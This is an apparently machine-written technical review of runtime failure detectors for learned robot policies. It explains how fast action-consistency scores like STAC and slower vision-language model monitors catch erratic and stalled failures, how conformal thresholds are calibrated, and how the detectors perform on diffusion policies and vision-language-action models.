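# Pairing fast statistical failure detectors with vision-language model reasoning about robot failures

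## How learned robot policies fail and how monitors are judged

Runtime monitoring means checking, while a robot works, whether it is failing at its task. It is most needed for robots that run a learned policy, a neural network trained on examples, instead of given hand-written rules, to turn camera images and readings of the robot's own state into movements. When a learned policy goes wrong, the arms keep moving and there is no error message, so something outside the policy has to detect the failure. Since 2024, researchers have built monitors with two tiers. The fast tier is a numerical score that takes little compute and is updated every time the policy plans its next movements. The slow tier is a vision-language model (VLM), a large model that answers text questions about images or video in text.

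### Policies, rollouts and action chunks

Most manipulation policies come from imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Some policies handle one task, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a VLM and follows written instructions across many tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November.

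VLAs still fail often. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes them as highly sensitive to the shape, position and look of objects, to lighting and to the wording of the instruction, with failures that designers may be unable to foresee. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a general-purpose model beat all nine specialised robot policies on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated manipulation tasks, but its success rate was only 57.1%. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's GR00T model, fine-tuned on eight tabletop tasks, failed in 254 of 399 runs on a real arm.

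Each of those 399 runs is a rollout, one complete attempt at a task that ends in success or at the time limit. During a rollout, the policy repeatedly predicts an action chunk, which is a sequence of several future actions. The robot executes only the first few, then the policy takes in new sensor data and predicts another chunk.

In the simulated Close Box task from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a rollout lasts at most 120 time steps, or 24 seconds. The policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions and the robot executes 4, so a new chunk arrives every 0.8 seconds and a full-length rollout contains 30 chunks. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 12 steps. For example, the chunks starting at steps 0 and 4 both cover steps 4 to 15. The fast detector in the next section compares these overlapping predictions. The amount of overlap varies widely between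 policies. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports that the VLA π0 predicts 50 actions and executes 5, while OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its predictions don't overlap.

Many of these policies are generative, which means they draw each chunk of actions at random from a learned distribution. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the distribution may include both routes, and two samples drawn at the same instant can look completely different. This variety is therefore normal, but switching routes halfway past the obstacle is a sign of trouble.

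### Two ways to fail at closing a box

In Close Box, two one-armed mobile robots have to fold up the two side lids of a box and then, together, the larger back lid. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with boxes of the sizes seen in training, and in 41% when Agia and colleagues scaled the boxes beyond that range.

In an erratic failure, the planned actions keep changing inconsistently. For example, one chunk would carry an arm over a side lid, the next would carry it around the lid, and the third would take it over again. The arm follows part of each and hits the lid. In a task-progression failure, the policy acts consistently but does not advance its task. For example, both arms close the side lids, then settle next to the open back lid and stay there until the 24 seconds run out, and each chunk is consistent with the one before. Placing an object firmly in the wrong spot is also a task-progression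 failure.

The erratic failure needs an alarm within a second or two, because a collision can damage the box, knock things over or leave the robot in a state that is hard to reset. The stalled arms do little harm by standing still, and nobody could diagnose the stall quickly. A picture taken ten seconds in, with the back lid open and the arms beside it, could equally come from a slow rollout that will succeed. The sign of failure is that nothing changes, which takes time to observe. Watching for longer also requires information about the task and how much of the time limit remains.

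Agia and colleagues define task-progression failures as all failures that are not erratic, though they concede that the two categories may need to be divided further. They label whole test sets rather than individual rollouts, based on which kind of failure a change to the scene mostly produces. A "task-progression" test set can therefore contain some erratic rollouts.

Later studies of VLA failures classify them differently and suggest that smooth failures are common. Ma and colleagues found three recurring patterns in simulation: repeating an ineffective action such as a missed grasp, settling into a nearly fixed pose, and making large movements that lead nowhere. Successive chunks agree closely in the first pattern, and the actions shrink to almost nothing in the second. The chunks become less consistent only in the third. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorted the instructions on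 which two VLAs failed in a simulated benchmark. In about half of them (47% for one model, 50% for the other), the policy misunderstood the task, typically by misreading a spatial phrase. In another 25% and 22%, it picked the wrong object, which a policy may do while moving smoothly.

Physical execution errors account for a larger share of failures on real hardware. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute 56.7% of their real-arm failures to grasping and only 1.2% to a wrong object, whereas wrong objects made up 37.0% of the same model family's failures in one simulated benchmark. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a comparison on a low-cost arm, also found consistently high rates of execution failure for every policy, including those with good scene understanding. None of these labels maps cleanly onto the two categories. For instance, Podolinsky and colleagues' label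 "stuck or no progress" covers both oscillating, which is erratic, and freezing, which is not. The mix of failures depends on the policy and the task, so a designer who does not know it in advance has reason to monitor for both categories.

Two designs from 2024 set the pattern for pairing a fast detector with a slower language or vision-language model. Sentinel, a monitor by Agia and colleagues, runs a fast consistency score and a VLM in parallel and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which was built for fast-moving robots such as drones. AESOP continuously runs a quick check for unfamiliar observations and calls a slower language model only when the check detects one.

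### Counting alarms

Three numbers describe a monitor's performance. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it does so. Many papers report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. The detection time is when the first alarm occurs in a failed rollout.

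A single false alarm at any time makes a successful rollout count as an error, so a monitor that checks a Close Box rollout at each of its 30 chunks has 30 chances to get it wrong. The table illustrates this with invented counts for 100 successful full-length rollouts, or 3,000 checks, and a detector that fires wrongly at 1% of checks.

| How the false alarms fall | Checks with an alarm | Rate per time step | Rollouts with an alarm | False-alarm rate per rollout |
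|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched, 10 in each of 3 rollouts | 30 of 3,000 | 1% | 3 of 100 | 3% |
| Independent at every check | about 30 of 3,000 | 1% | about 26 of 100 | 26% |
| Spread, 1 in each of 30 rollouts | 30 of 3,000 | 1% | 30 of 100 | 30% |

The middle row follows from $1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$. A monitor with a 1% rate per time step can therefore interrupt almost no good work or nearly a third of it. The rate per rollout is what matters to someone who has to restart the robot after each alarm.

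Scoring detectors on single time steps instead of whole rollouts can also reverse their ranking. Ma and colleagues compared several detectors on π0, using tasks they had not seen, and measured the chance that a failing case receives a higher score than a normal one (50% is guessing). With whole rollouts as the cases, the detector from *ActProbe* (2026), which reads only the action chunks, scored 69.5%, and SAFE-MLP, which reads the policy's internal activations, scored 67.7%. With single time steps as the cases, the *ActProbe* detector scored 55.4% and SAFE-MLP scored 76.6%.

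Recoveries complicate the count further. A robot may miss a grasp, drift for three seconds, then try again and succeed. Ma and colleagues label those three seconds as failing, so an alarm during them is correct when scored per time step. The same alarm is false when scored per rollout, because the robot completed the task.

Average detection time excludes missed failures, so a detector can look fast by catching only the early, obvious cases. The detection rate does not account for timing, so an alarm at second 23 of a 24-second rollout counts as much as one at second 5. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore label a failure time, the point at which the responsible mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over, and count only alarms raised by then. This test is stricter and more useful for preventing damage, but it requires a person, or in their case a VLM with access to the finished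 video, to decide when each failure began.

Finally, neither rate tells an operator how far to trust a particular alarm. That depends on how often the policy fails in the first place. With failure share $p$, detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

For the same $D$ and $F$, a smaller share of a monitor's alarms is correct when the policy fails less often. On the resized boxes, where 59% of rollouts fail, 96% of the alarms from a hypothetical monitor with $D = 90\%$ and $F = 5\%$ would be correct. On the familiar boxes, where 9% fail, only 64% would be correct, so more than a third of the interruptions would be needless.

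### Setting a threshold from past successes

Turning a numerical score into an alarm requires a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold to bound the false-alarm rate without assuming a particular shape for the score's distribution.

1. Collect $M$ successful rollouts.
2. Reduce each to one number, the highest value that its score reached. Sentinel's fast score is a running total of the disagreement between successive chunks and can never fall, so its final value serves.
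3. Sort the $M$ numbers from smallest to largest.
4. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\delta$, take the number at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With $M = 50$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the position is $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, rounded up to 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest score, or the second largest.

This works because a new successful rollout, if it is the same sort as the 50 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the scores are ranked together. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top two places, which has probability $2/51$, or 3.9%. The 48th score would have been too low a threshold, because a new score would exceed it with probability $3/51$, or 5.9%. Each rollout is ranked by its highest score, so the bound holds per rollout, however many checks the rollout contains.

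The rule needs at least 19 successful rollouts to give a 5% bound. With ten, the position is $11 \times 0.95 = 10.45$, which rounds up to 11, but there are only ten scores. Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in such cases, which switches the detector off. Agia and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task but only 10 for their one real-world task, pushing a chair under a table. Even setting the threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only a bound of $1/11$, about 9%, so the nominal 5% bound is not proven for the real robot.

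The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets. A team calibrates once, and if its 50 rollouts happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold stays too low. For $M = 50$ and $\delta = 5\%$, about 28% of calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, although only about 3% give one above 10%. A team that needs assurance about the particular threshold on its robot has to collect more rollouts or aim for a lower $\delta$.

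A bigger problem is the assumption that the calibration rollouts and the new successful rollout are independent draws from the same distribution. When Agia and colleagues tried to save effort by calibrating on the policy's training demonstrations, false alarms rose significantly, because the states that a policy reaches by itself differ from those in its demonstrations. They also removed successful rollouts with unacceptable behaviour, such as damaging lids, so that the detector would not treat damage as normal. That is sensible, but the bound then covers only successes without such behaviour.

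Podolinsky and colleagues measured how the false-alarm rate changes when the assumption fails. They applied the same threshold rule to a small network that scores a VLA's internal activations, in 14 runs with different splits of a simulated benchmark. With a 20% target, the false-alarm rate on familiar tasks averaged 19.2%, as the theory predicts, though only 8 of the 14 runs met the target. Some of the variation between runs comes from the small test sets. On tasks absent from calibration, the average was 37.2%, and 3 runs met the target. With a 30% target, the average on new tasks was 56.9%.

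This is a problem because unfamiliar conditions are the reason for having a monitor. Four in ten rollouts with the resized boxes still succeed, and the calibration doesn't limit how many of those the detector will interrupt. It also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures, because it uses no failed rollouts, and a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy every false-alarm bound while detecting no failures.

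## The fast detector and its calibrated threshold

A calibrated threshold helps only if the score is higher in failing rollouts than in successful ones. Sentinel's fast score is STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). It is based on the idea that a policy in familiar conditions plans nearly the same movements now as it planned a moment ago. Agia and colleagues explain this by treating the policy as if it contained a model of how the scene will respond to its actions. The new plan continues the old one if the scene develops as that model predicts, but the two plans differ if, for example, a box lid ends up somewhere unexpected.

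### From overlapping chunks to a running total

In Close Box, successive chunks share 12 time steps. STAC turns this overlap into an alarm in five steps.

1. At each policy step, draw a batch of chunks from the policy. Agia and colleagues drew 32 in Close Box, of which the robot needs only one to act on.
2. Cut each chunk down to the 12 shared steps. An action in Close Box consists of 14 numbers, and STAC ignores the two that open and close the grippers, because on-off commands make the comparison less reliable. Each segment is then a list of 12 × 12 = 144 numbers.
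3. Measure the distance between the old batch of segments and the new batch.
4. Add this distance to a running total.
5. Raise an alarm as soon as the total exceeds the threshold.

The main distance in the simulated tests is the maximum mean discrepancy. It equals the average similarity within the old batch, plus the average similarity within the new batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two batches. If $x$ and $x'$ are segments from the old batch $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are segments from the new batch $Q$, then

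$$\hat D(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right).$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical segments and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $\beta$ sets how far apart two segments must be to count as different.

To illustrate the formula using the obstacle with a route on either side, suppose that two segments have similarity 1 if they take the same route and 0 if they don't.

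| Old batch | New batch | Similarity within old | Similarity within new | Similarity between | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, nothing has changed, so the distance is zero. STAC needs batches because two single chunks from the same policy would take different routes half the time, which would look like a change of plan. The second row shows a policy settling on a route as the robot gets close, which also happens in good rollouts. The third row shows a complete switch, and a policy that keeps alternating adds 2 to the total with each switch.

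Agia and colleagues tested whether the batches matter by building a simpler score, which measures the distance from the chunk the robot is executing to the most similar newly sampled chunk. On the resized boxes, this score raised an alarm in 73% of successful rollouts, compared with 7% for STAC. The number of samples a policy needs depends on how many different plans it might produce. For Push Chair and PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into a target position, Agia and colleagues drew 256 chunks at each step.

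Adding up the distances lets STAC catch a slight jitter that doesn't look alarming at any single step, but it also slows the response. The threshold lies near the top of the totals that successful rollouts reach by their end, so a rollout that goes wrong in its third second must accumulate more disagreement than almost any complete success before STAC raises an alarm. STAC is fast in that each update takes little computation, but this doesn't ensure an early alarm.

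### Why the bound covers the whole rollout

The running total also gives a short proof that the false-alarm bound holds per rollout. Let $D_i$ be the $i$-th distance, $\eta_j = D_1 + \dots + D_j$ the total after $j$ comparisons, $n$ the number of comparisons in a rollout, and $\gamma$ the threshold.

- No distance is negative, so the total never decreases: $\eta_1 \le \eta_2 \le \dots \le \eta_n$.
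- If $\eta_j > \gamma$ at any point, then $\eta_n \ge \eta_j > \gamma$, so the final total also exceeds the threshold.
- Conversely, if the final total exceeds the threshold, there was an alarm at the last check at the latest.

"An alarm at some point" and "a final total above the threshold" are therefore the same event, and

$$P(\eta_j > \gamma \text{ for some } j) = P(\eta_n > \gamma) \le \delta.$$

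The last inequality is the conformal rule applied to the final totals. That rule requires independent numbers. The distances within one rollout are far from independent, because each depends on what the robot did before, so the proof uses one number per rollout. Calibrating each of the 29 comparisons in a Close Box rollout separately and adding up the risks would allow each comparison only a 0.17% chance of a false alarm. Certifying a level that low would take 579 successful rollouts, whereas a single threshold on the final total needs 19.

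The first step of the proof requires scores that are never negative. The maximum mean discrepancy meets this condition if its averages include each segment's similarity to itself. Agia and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution accounts for samples from another. The exact KL divergence is never negative, but they estimate it from a finite batch, and the estimate can fall below zero. The total could then drop and end below an earlier peak. Calibrating on the highest total in each rollout would restore the proof. The gap is probably small in practice, but it affects the one real-robot test, which used a KL version.

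### How much 50 or 10 rollouts can certify

The 5% bound applies on average over calibrations, and a team has only one. With 50 successful rollouts, where the threshold is the second-highest final total, the true false-alarm rate $F$ exceeds a level $x$ exactly when at most one of the 50 came from the top share $x$ of all successful rollouts, ranked by final total. Assuming that ties don't occur, this has probability

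$$P(F > x) = (1-x)^{50} + 50x(1-x)^{49}.$$

At $x = 9.1\%$ the probability is 5%. One team in twenty therefore gets a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%, nearly double the target, and cannot tell this from its 50 calibration rollouts.

The problem is worse in Push Chair, where ten successful rollouts are too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate with any finite threshold. STAC did raise alarms in that test, so its threshold was finite and lacked that guarantee. The table shows what would happen if the threshold were the highest of the ten totals, the most cautious finite choice. It also includes a calibration set large enough to give 95% confidence in the particular threshold.

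| Successful rollouts | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Calibrations with a true rate above 5% | Rate exceeded in 1 of 20 calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Highest total | 9.1% | 60% | 26% |
| 50 | Second-highest total | 3.9% | 28% | 9.1% |
| 59 | Highest total | 1.7% | 4.8% | just under 5% |

Using nine more rollouts than Agia and colleagues did in simulation would therefore give much stronger assurance, but it would also raise the threshold, so the detector would catch fewer failures and catch them later.

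The Push Chair test was also too small to reveal a bad threshold. STAC raised one false alarm in ten successful rollouts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the true false alarm rate.

Whether STAC catches failures, and whether it stays quiet when the policy copes with an unfamiliar box, are questions that calibration leaves to experiment.

### STAC alone on diffusion policies

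Agia and colleagues ran their experiments on diffusion policies, which produce a chunk by starting from random numbers and removing noise in many small steps. Each policy learned one task from 15 to 200 demonstrations. The table gives STAC's results without the VLM. The simulation results combine familiar and changed conditions.

| Task | Main kind of failure | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
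|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box | Erratic | 99% | 6% |
| Close Box | Task-progression | 65% | 3% |
| Cover Object | Task-progression | 12% | 7% |
| Push Chair (real robot) | Erratic, but also easy to see | 80% | 10% |

STAC worked as intended on the erratic failures in Close Box. It also raised no alarm in 93% of the successful rollouts with resized boxes, although no theorem guaranteed this. Agia and colleagues compared it with three scores that measure how unusual the current camera image or point cloud is. All three raised an alarm in every successful rollout with a resized box, because an unusual box is a poor guide to whether the policy will fail. STAC uses only the policy's plans, which evidently stayed consistent when the policy closed the unfamiliar box.

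Part of the 99% detection rate could come from duration. A running total grows with every comparison, so if successful rollouts end early and failed ones use the full time limit, the failures have more chances to cross the threshold. But Agia and colleagues summed the variance of the policy's sampled actions in the same way and detected only 26% of the same failures, so duration cannot be the whole explanation.

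The alarms were not especially early, coming an average of 7.2 seconds into the rollout with familiar boxes and 14.7 seconds with resized ones, out of a limit of 24 seconds. These times don't measure how long the robot had already been behaving erratically, so they leave open whether STAC would stop an arm before it hits a lid.

In Cover Object, two robots must lay a blanket over a box within 13 seconds. The policy typically fails by letting go of the blanket before reaching the box, and its plans remain consistent when it does. STAC's detection rate of 12% is barely above its false-alarm rate of 7%, so an alarm gives almost no information about this kind of failure. The 65% in Close Box is harder to interpret. Some rollouts in that test set may have been erratic, since the labels apply to whole test sets, or a stalled policy may still waver enough to raise the total.

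The two categories are also hard to separate in PushT. The policy usually fails by leaving the block in roughly the right place but with the wrong orientation, which sounds like a task-progression failure. Yet STAC was the only score to exceed 90% balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the true negative rate).

In the PushT tests, STAC's detection rate also depended on how often the policy replanned. STAC detected 95% of failures when the policy executed 8 of its 16 planned actions before generating a new chunk. The rate fell to 78% with 4 actions and 61% with 2, while false alarms stayed below 5%. Agia and colleagues attribute the drop to how little the scene changes in two steps, which leaves successive plans similar even in a failing rollout. The length of the chunk mattered less. In Close Box, detection stayed between 88% and 96% for chunks of 8, 12 and 16 actions. Making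 a policy replan more often, perhaps to make it more responsive, may therefore weaken the monitor even if the monitor itself is unchanged.

### The same score on vision-language-action models

VLAs are much larger than these policies and cover many tasks. Agia's March 2026 dissertation still listed monitoring such high-capacity policies as future work. Other researchers have tried STAC on VLAs, with results ranging from good to useless.

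Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Progress Probes P²*, where they compare STAC with their own monitor, which needs less compute. They fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on 5,000 simulated demonstrations and recorded 600 rollouts, half of them failures, on six tasks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a failure scores higher than a success, so guessing gives 0.5. STAC reached 0.477. In a sample of this size, an uninformative score would typically fall within about 0.024 of 0.5, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. When scored on single time steps, STAC reached 0.442.

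STAC did no better on a real robot arm. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 20 rollouts on each of six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. STAC averaged about 0.45 on single time steps and scored between 0.31 and 0.59 on individual tasks.

A better threshold does not help when a detector's scores for failures look just like its scores for successes. Suppose a team calibrated STAC on 50 successful π0.5 rollouts. It would interrupt about 4% of new successes, but if its scores did not distinguish failures from successes, it would also catch only about 4% of the failures.

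The policy's actions did contain usable information. A score from another monitor, FIPER, measures the uncertainty in the predicted actions and reached 0.793 on the same simulated rollouts. Its advantage shrank on the real arm, where the score averaged between 0.57 and 0.59.

*SAFE* (2025), an earlier study of failure detection for VLAs, reports more mixed results. It tests STAC on three combinations of a VLA and a simulated benchmark, with separate figures for "seen" tasks, which were used to train the detectors that need training, and "unseen" tasks, which were not.

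| VLA and benchmark | AUROC, seen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST on LIBERO | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| π0 on SimplerEnv | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| π0 on LIBERO | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The good result on π0-FAST fits STAC's purpose of detecting erratic failures. When that model fails on LIBERO, its predicted actions typically become unstable and the arm moves into strange positions. The other figures are less certain than they look. For π0 on the unseen LIBERO tasks, the standard deviation across three different divisions of the tasks was 0.21.

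The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout on success and lets failures run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed time would look perfect. *SAFE* therefore compares all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one. This is fairer, but it hides failures that begin late, which could lower STAC's figures.

The simplest possible explanation for the results near 0.5 is that most of the failures were smooth. STAC was close to guessing in Cover Object too, and VLAs often fail by repeating a missed grasp or picking the wrong object. Bhardwaj and colleagues pooled all failures, so STAC might still have caught a minority of erratic ones in their data. The replanning rate may also have contributed. In the set-up of Ma and colleagues, π0 executes only 5 of its 50 planned actions before replanning, and STAC lost sensitivity in PushT when the policy executed fewer actions at a time.

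A shortage of samples is a weaker explanation. The tests in *SAFE* used 10 chunks per step, far fewer than the 32 or 256 in the original experiments. But a simplified version with a single chunk per step reached 0.68 and 0.69 on π0 in LIBERO, well above the version with 10. If too few samples were the problem, the version with 10 should have scored higher. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

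Sampling also takes longer on a large model. On the graphics card used in *SAFE*, drawing 10 chunks instead of one made π0 take 1.52 times as long to respond and π0-FAST 2.21 times as long. Bhardwaj and colleagues list 0.4 milliseconds for STAC, but that can only cover comparing chunks the policy has already produced. STAC cannot run on VLAs whose predictions don't overlap, such as OpenVLA.

A designer therefore cannot assume that STAC, the detector from Sentinel, will detect the erratic failures of a VLA. The designer needs to test the score on failed and successful rollouts of the particular policy, ideally with the failures sorted by kind. If the score is uninformative, running it beside a VLM would add false alarms and few useful detections. Calibration is also difficult in practice because Agia and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task, and a VLA may receive an instruction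 for which nobody has collected rollouts.

### Other fast scores

Two other families of score can serve the same purpose. The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that estimates how likely a rollout is to fail from the VLA's internal activations. It is trained on both successful and failed rollouts, and its conformal threshold changes over the course of a rollout. Novelty scores need only successful rollouts, and measure how far the current image or the policy's activations lie from those seen before. In the simulated π0.5 tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the simpler of two SAFE networks reached an AUROC of 0.93, and 0.90 on tasks left out of its training. Three novelty scores reached 0.87 to 0.90 but fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 on left-out tasks, where the inputs are unfamiliar whether or not the robot is failing. With π0-FAST on a real arm, however, even the best SAFE network reached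 only 0.64 on unseen tasks.

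## The slow detector and how it judges progress

STAC has little to detect when the arms in Close Box stall beside the open back lid. Recognizing this failure requires seeing the scene and knowing the task. Sentinel's slow tier is a VLM monitor, which receives a video of the rollout so far and is prompted to assess whether the robot is still likely to finish. It needs no failed rollouts or numerical threshold. Agia and colleagues tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three general-purpose models from 2024, without further training. Those models are now out of date, but later studies have reused the prompt.

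### What the model receives and writes

Each query has four parts:

- a statement of the model's role, which is to watch a household robot and decide whether it is making progress or failing;
- camera frames from the start of the rollout to the present, about one per second;
- a detailed description of the task, which for Close Box gives the order in which to fold the lids, and adds that the box does not move and that the grippers should not grasp the lids;
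- the elapsed time and the time limit.

The model then writes its output in a fixed order:

1. questions whose answers would describe the full motion of the robot and the relevant objects;
2. answers to those questions, with visual detail;
3. an analysis that compares the progress so far with the time used;
4. a verdict, either "ok" or "failure".

For the stalled arms, a good output might include the questions "Which lids have closed?" and "Are the arms still moving?" The answers would be that both side lids are closed and that the arms have stayed in place for six frames, and the conclusion would be that the back lid will probably stay open. Agia and colleagues found that the model described the video more accurately and reached better verdicts when it wrote its own questions than when the researchers supplied them.

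Everything after the second stage depends on that stage's answers. If the model mistakes a closed lid for an open one, it will reach the wrong verdict even if its reasoning is sound. Claude and Gemini often made this mistake in Close Box.

The staged output does not always help. In *Scaling Cross-Environment Failure Reasoning Data for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with and without Sentinel's prompt on five sets of robot questions. The prompt lowered accuracy on four of them, in one case from 79% to 66%, and made no difference on the fifth. Pacaud and colleagues think the fixed format constrains the model's reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because Agia and colleagues wrote the prompt for a robot in the middle of its task, whereas two of the five sets asked whether a written plan was correct and the others asked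 whether a step had succeeded.

### The role of the clock

Suppose the video shows both side lids closed and the arms moving towards the back lid. If the time limit is 24 seconds, the robot is on schedule at 12 seconds, but at 23 seconds it will almost certainly run out of time. The model could estimate the elapsed time by counting frames, but the frames don't show the limit. Sentinel therefore includes both numbers in the prompt and instructs the model to compare them. Because the robot moves slowly, Sentinel also instructs the model to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time.

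These instructions make the verdict depend on the clock. Early in a rollout they favour "ok", since almost any robot could still finish. Near the limit the only remaining question is whether the task is complete, and a model that cannot see this may answer from the clock alone. This happened when Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the current image in Close Box. It answered "failure" in every successful rollout. In a typical false alarm from this test, the model wrote that the lids were not visible, inferred that they were not folded, noted that 30 of 30 seconds had passed and concluded that the robot had failed. (The real limit was 24 seconds, so the prompt apparently counted each of the 30 chunks as one second.)

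The clock also affects how the detection rates should be read. Agia and colleagues queried the model only twice per rollout. They do not list the verdicts by query, but their average detection times reveal the split. In Cover Object the queries came at 5.6 and 12.0 seconds, the second less than a second before the limit. In Close Box the last query came at 23.2 seconds, and a first query at 11.2 seconds fits the published averages. If a share $f$ of the detections came at the first query, the average detection time is

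$$23.2 - 12f \text{ seconds}.$$

In the Close Box test with mostly task-progression failures, GPT-4o's average detection time under changed conditions was 22.0 seconds, so $f$ was 10%. With the familiar boxes included, the published rates imply that GPT-4o detected 46 of 52 failures, 41 of them only at the last query. In Cover Object, the best version of the monitor had an average detection time of exactly 12.0 seconds, so all 29 of its detections came at the last query.

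A verdict at 23.2 seconds gives almost no early warning, even before adding the model's response time. In these tests the VLM monitor mostly worked as a check on whether the task was complete. That is still useful because, unlike a timer, it can distinguish an open box from a closed one and stop a robot from packing the open one. But the tests provide little evidence about whether the model can recognise a stall while there is time to intervene.

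More frequent queries would give it the chance to do so, but they would also give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. The false-alarm rates that Agia and colleagues report apply to only two queries per rollout.

### Results with the models of 2024

The table shows the results for the VLM monitor without STAC. The Close Box rows come from the test with mostly erratic failures.

| Task | Model | Input | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
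|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box | GPT-4o | One image | 100% | 100% |
| Close Box | GPT-4o | Video | 77% | 9% |
| Close Box | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Video | 100% | 45% |
| Close Box | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Video | 55% | 65% |
| Cover Object | GPT-4o | Video | 100% | 95% |
| Cover Object | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Video | 100% | 100% |
| Cover Object | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One image | 71% | 18% |
| Cover Object | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Video | 79% | 16% |
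| Push Chair (real robot) | GPT-4o | Video | 90% | 0% |

In Close Box, GPT-4o correctly answered "ok" in 91% of successful rollouts when given video. With single images, none of the three models did so in more than 7%. Agia and colleagues explain that a model cannot identify the lids or tell whether they have closed unless it is shown them open at the start.

The paper concludes that single images are insufficient in general, but its results in Cover Object do not support this. Claude's false-alarm rate there was 18% with one image and 16% with video. A blanket draped over a box is easy to recognise in a single picture. Whether the monitor needs video therefore depends on whether the final scene shows that the task is complete.

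The choice of model mattered even more, and no model did well in both simulated tasks. GPT-4o raised an alarm in 95% of successful Cover Object rollouts. Claude did well in Cover Object, but in Close Box it raised alarms more often in successes than in failures. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude for Cover Object, apparently after comparing the models on the same rollouts from which they report results, so the figures for the chosen models may slightly overstate their performance. More importantly, a team with a new task cannot know in advance which model will work. The monitor needs no training, but the team needs labelled rollouts, including failures, to check that it works.

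The real-robot result is the best in the table. GPT-4o caught nine of ten failures in Push Chair and raised no false alarms in ten successes. Agia and colleagues suggest that real camera images resemble the model's training data more closely than rendered ones. The failures were also easy to see, because the chair turned away as the robot pushed it. With only ten successes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

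### A majority vote over three prompts

To reduce Claude's false alarms in Cover Object, Agia and colleagues queried it with three different prompts and took the majority verdict. The first was the basic prompt, the second added a video of a successful rollout, and the third added pictures of the scene after successful rollouts. Both additions use only successes, so the monitor still needs no examples of failure.

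If the three verdicts are independent and have error rates $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, at least two of them are wrong with probability

$$e_1e_2 + e_1e_3 + e_2e_3 - 2e_1e_2e_3.$$

For three prompts that each err 16% of the time, this gives about 7%. The last row of the table applies the formula to the actual rates.

| Prompt | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 79% | 16% |
| With a video of a success | 94% | 23% |
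| With pictures of the finished task | 76% | 7% |
| Majority of the three | 85% | 7% |
| Majority, if errors were independent | 93% | 6% |

The majority vote raised the share of successes without an alarm from 84% to 93%, about as much as expected if the prompts' errors were independent. It helped less with missed failures. The vote missed 15% of failures, about twice the 7% expected from independent errors, which suggests that the prompts tended to overlook the same ones. This could be chance, since the vote missed five failures where two or three were expected. But rewording a question plausibly does little for a model that misperceives the scene.

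A single query with pictures of the finished task had the same false-alarm rate as the majority vote over three queries, but the vote detected three more of the 34 failures. The number of votes for "failure" can also serve as a score with a calibrated threshold, which the next section explains.

### The same idea with newer models

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 with a prompt derived from Sentinel's. The models received one frame per second, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Each model used the earlier frames as context and scored the latest one from 0 (normal) to 10 (strongly abnormal), rather than giving a verdict.

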